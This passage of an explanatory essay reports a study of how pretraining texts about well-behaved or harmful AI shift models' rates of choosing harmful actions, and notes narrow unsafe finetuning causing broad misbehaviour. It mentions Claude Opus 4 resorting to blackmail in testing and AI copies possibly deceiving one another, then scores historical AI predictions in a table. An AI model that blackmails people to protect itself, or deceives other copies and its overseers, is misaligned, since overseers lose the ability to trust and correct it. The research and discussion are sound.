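Texts about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it extended to the new questions, while the effect of texts about harmful AI was small and didn't extend to them. Each question had only two options, so random answers would score 50%. The model trained on extra texts about harmful AI scored 51%, which is close to chance and isn't good evidence that it had acquired harmful tendencies.

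All four models then received the same further training as assistants, which included safety examples. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on texts about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra texts about harmful AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to remove, as Li and colleagues found in a 2025 study of undesirable text in early training. But when the researchers added the harmful texts only near the end of the original training, the increase in harmful choices persisted after the further training.

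In other experiments in 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training an otherwise well-behaved model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about well-behaved AI did not protect it against this effect.

The study has important limits. It tested models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than carrying out a long task with real tools, because small models can't do such tasks well enough to test. Training was too expensive to repeat from different random starting points, so some differences may be due to chance. The researchers' further training was also simpler than what leading companies use, and it focused more on misuse by people than on deception by AI. The added texts lowered the models' average score on seven ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

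Even so, the results make it harder to score predictions about AI behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares count Claude Opus 4's blackmail during testing as evidence for their theory. The model might have used blackmail as a means to its ends, as their theory suggests, or it might have reproduced a familiar plot about a threatened machine. Developers could help separate these explanations by training a similar model without such stories and repeating the test. The model in this study that had read few texts about AI still chose harmful actions in 31% of the matched cases, but a small model may sometimes choose a harmful action because it misunderstands the question.

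None of this shows that people should stop publishing warnings. The added documents totalled about 5.5 billion tokens for each model, so a single essay would make almost no difference. Many of the texts that improved behaviour also described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Forecasters writing about the merging system could likewise describe both how its copies might come to deceive one another and what a well-behaved copy would do instead.

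### What the record can show

| Prediction | Main method | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will normally be a tool (Karnofsky, 2012) | Base rate from existing software | Fairly accurate for early chatbots, less so once companies built agents |
| A planning tool will need components that are hard to specify and explain (Yudkowsky, 2012) | Causal model | Supported, though training supplied some of these components without a full explanation |
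| Oracles and genies can imitate each other (Bostrom, 2014) | Explicit definitions | Correct |
| People will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful (Gwern, 2016) | Causal model of what buyers want | Largely correct |
| Agents will learn better than tools (Gwern, 2016) | Proof from definitions, with examples | Mixed |
| AI will be logical but poor at language | Imagination, and base rates from older computers | Wrong |
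| AI will not understand human values | The same | Wrong in many everyday cases |
| AI will pass through a broadly human stage (Kurzweil, 2005; Bostrom, 2014) | Carrying over a human pattern of abilities | Has not happened |

The eight predictions in the table are far too few to show that causal models and definitions work better than base rates and imagination, and they don't amount to eight separate tests. The expectations about language and values both fit a picture of AI as a set of rules that programmers write by hand, and both failed for much the same reason once developers began to train models on human text. All eight predictions also concern a single kind of system, so they are weak evidence of how the same methods would do on another kind.

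Selecting predictions after the event makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 writers each answer five yes-or-no questions about future AI by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them gets all five right is

1 − (31/32)²⁰

or about 47%. If people later reread only that writer, they will see impressive foresight. The predictions in the table come from essays and books that people still discuss, and many others from the same years have probably been forgotten.

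The date of the assessment matters too. Someone who judged the tool dispute in 2023 might have favored Karnofsky, while someone who judges it in 2026 will probably favor Gwern. Neither Karnofsky nor Gwern gave a date by which the outcome should be clear, so a defender of either could always argue that it is too early to judge.

The record is more useful for finding out why a prediction failed. Karnofsky's reference class showed what software usually did, but not what customers would pay for once software could do more. The ladder of intelligence was based on the assumption that machines would combine abilities as people do. Anyone who makes a similar prediction about the merging system can check for similar flaws before the system exists. They can also make the prediction easier to score. For example, a forecaster who expects the copies to compete could write down what would count as competition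 and how often they expect it within a year of release.
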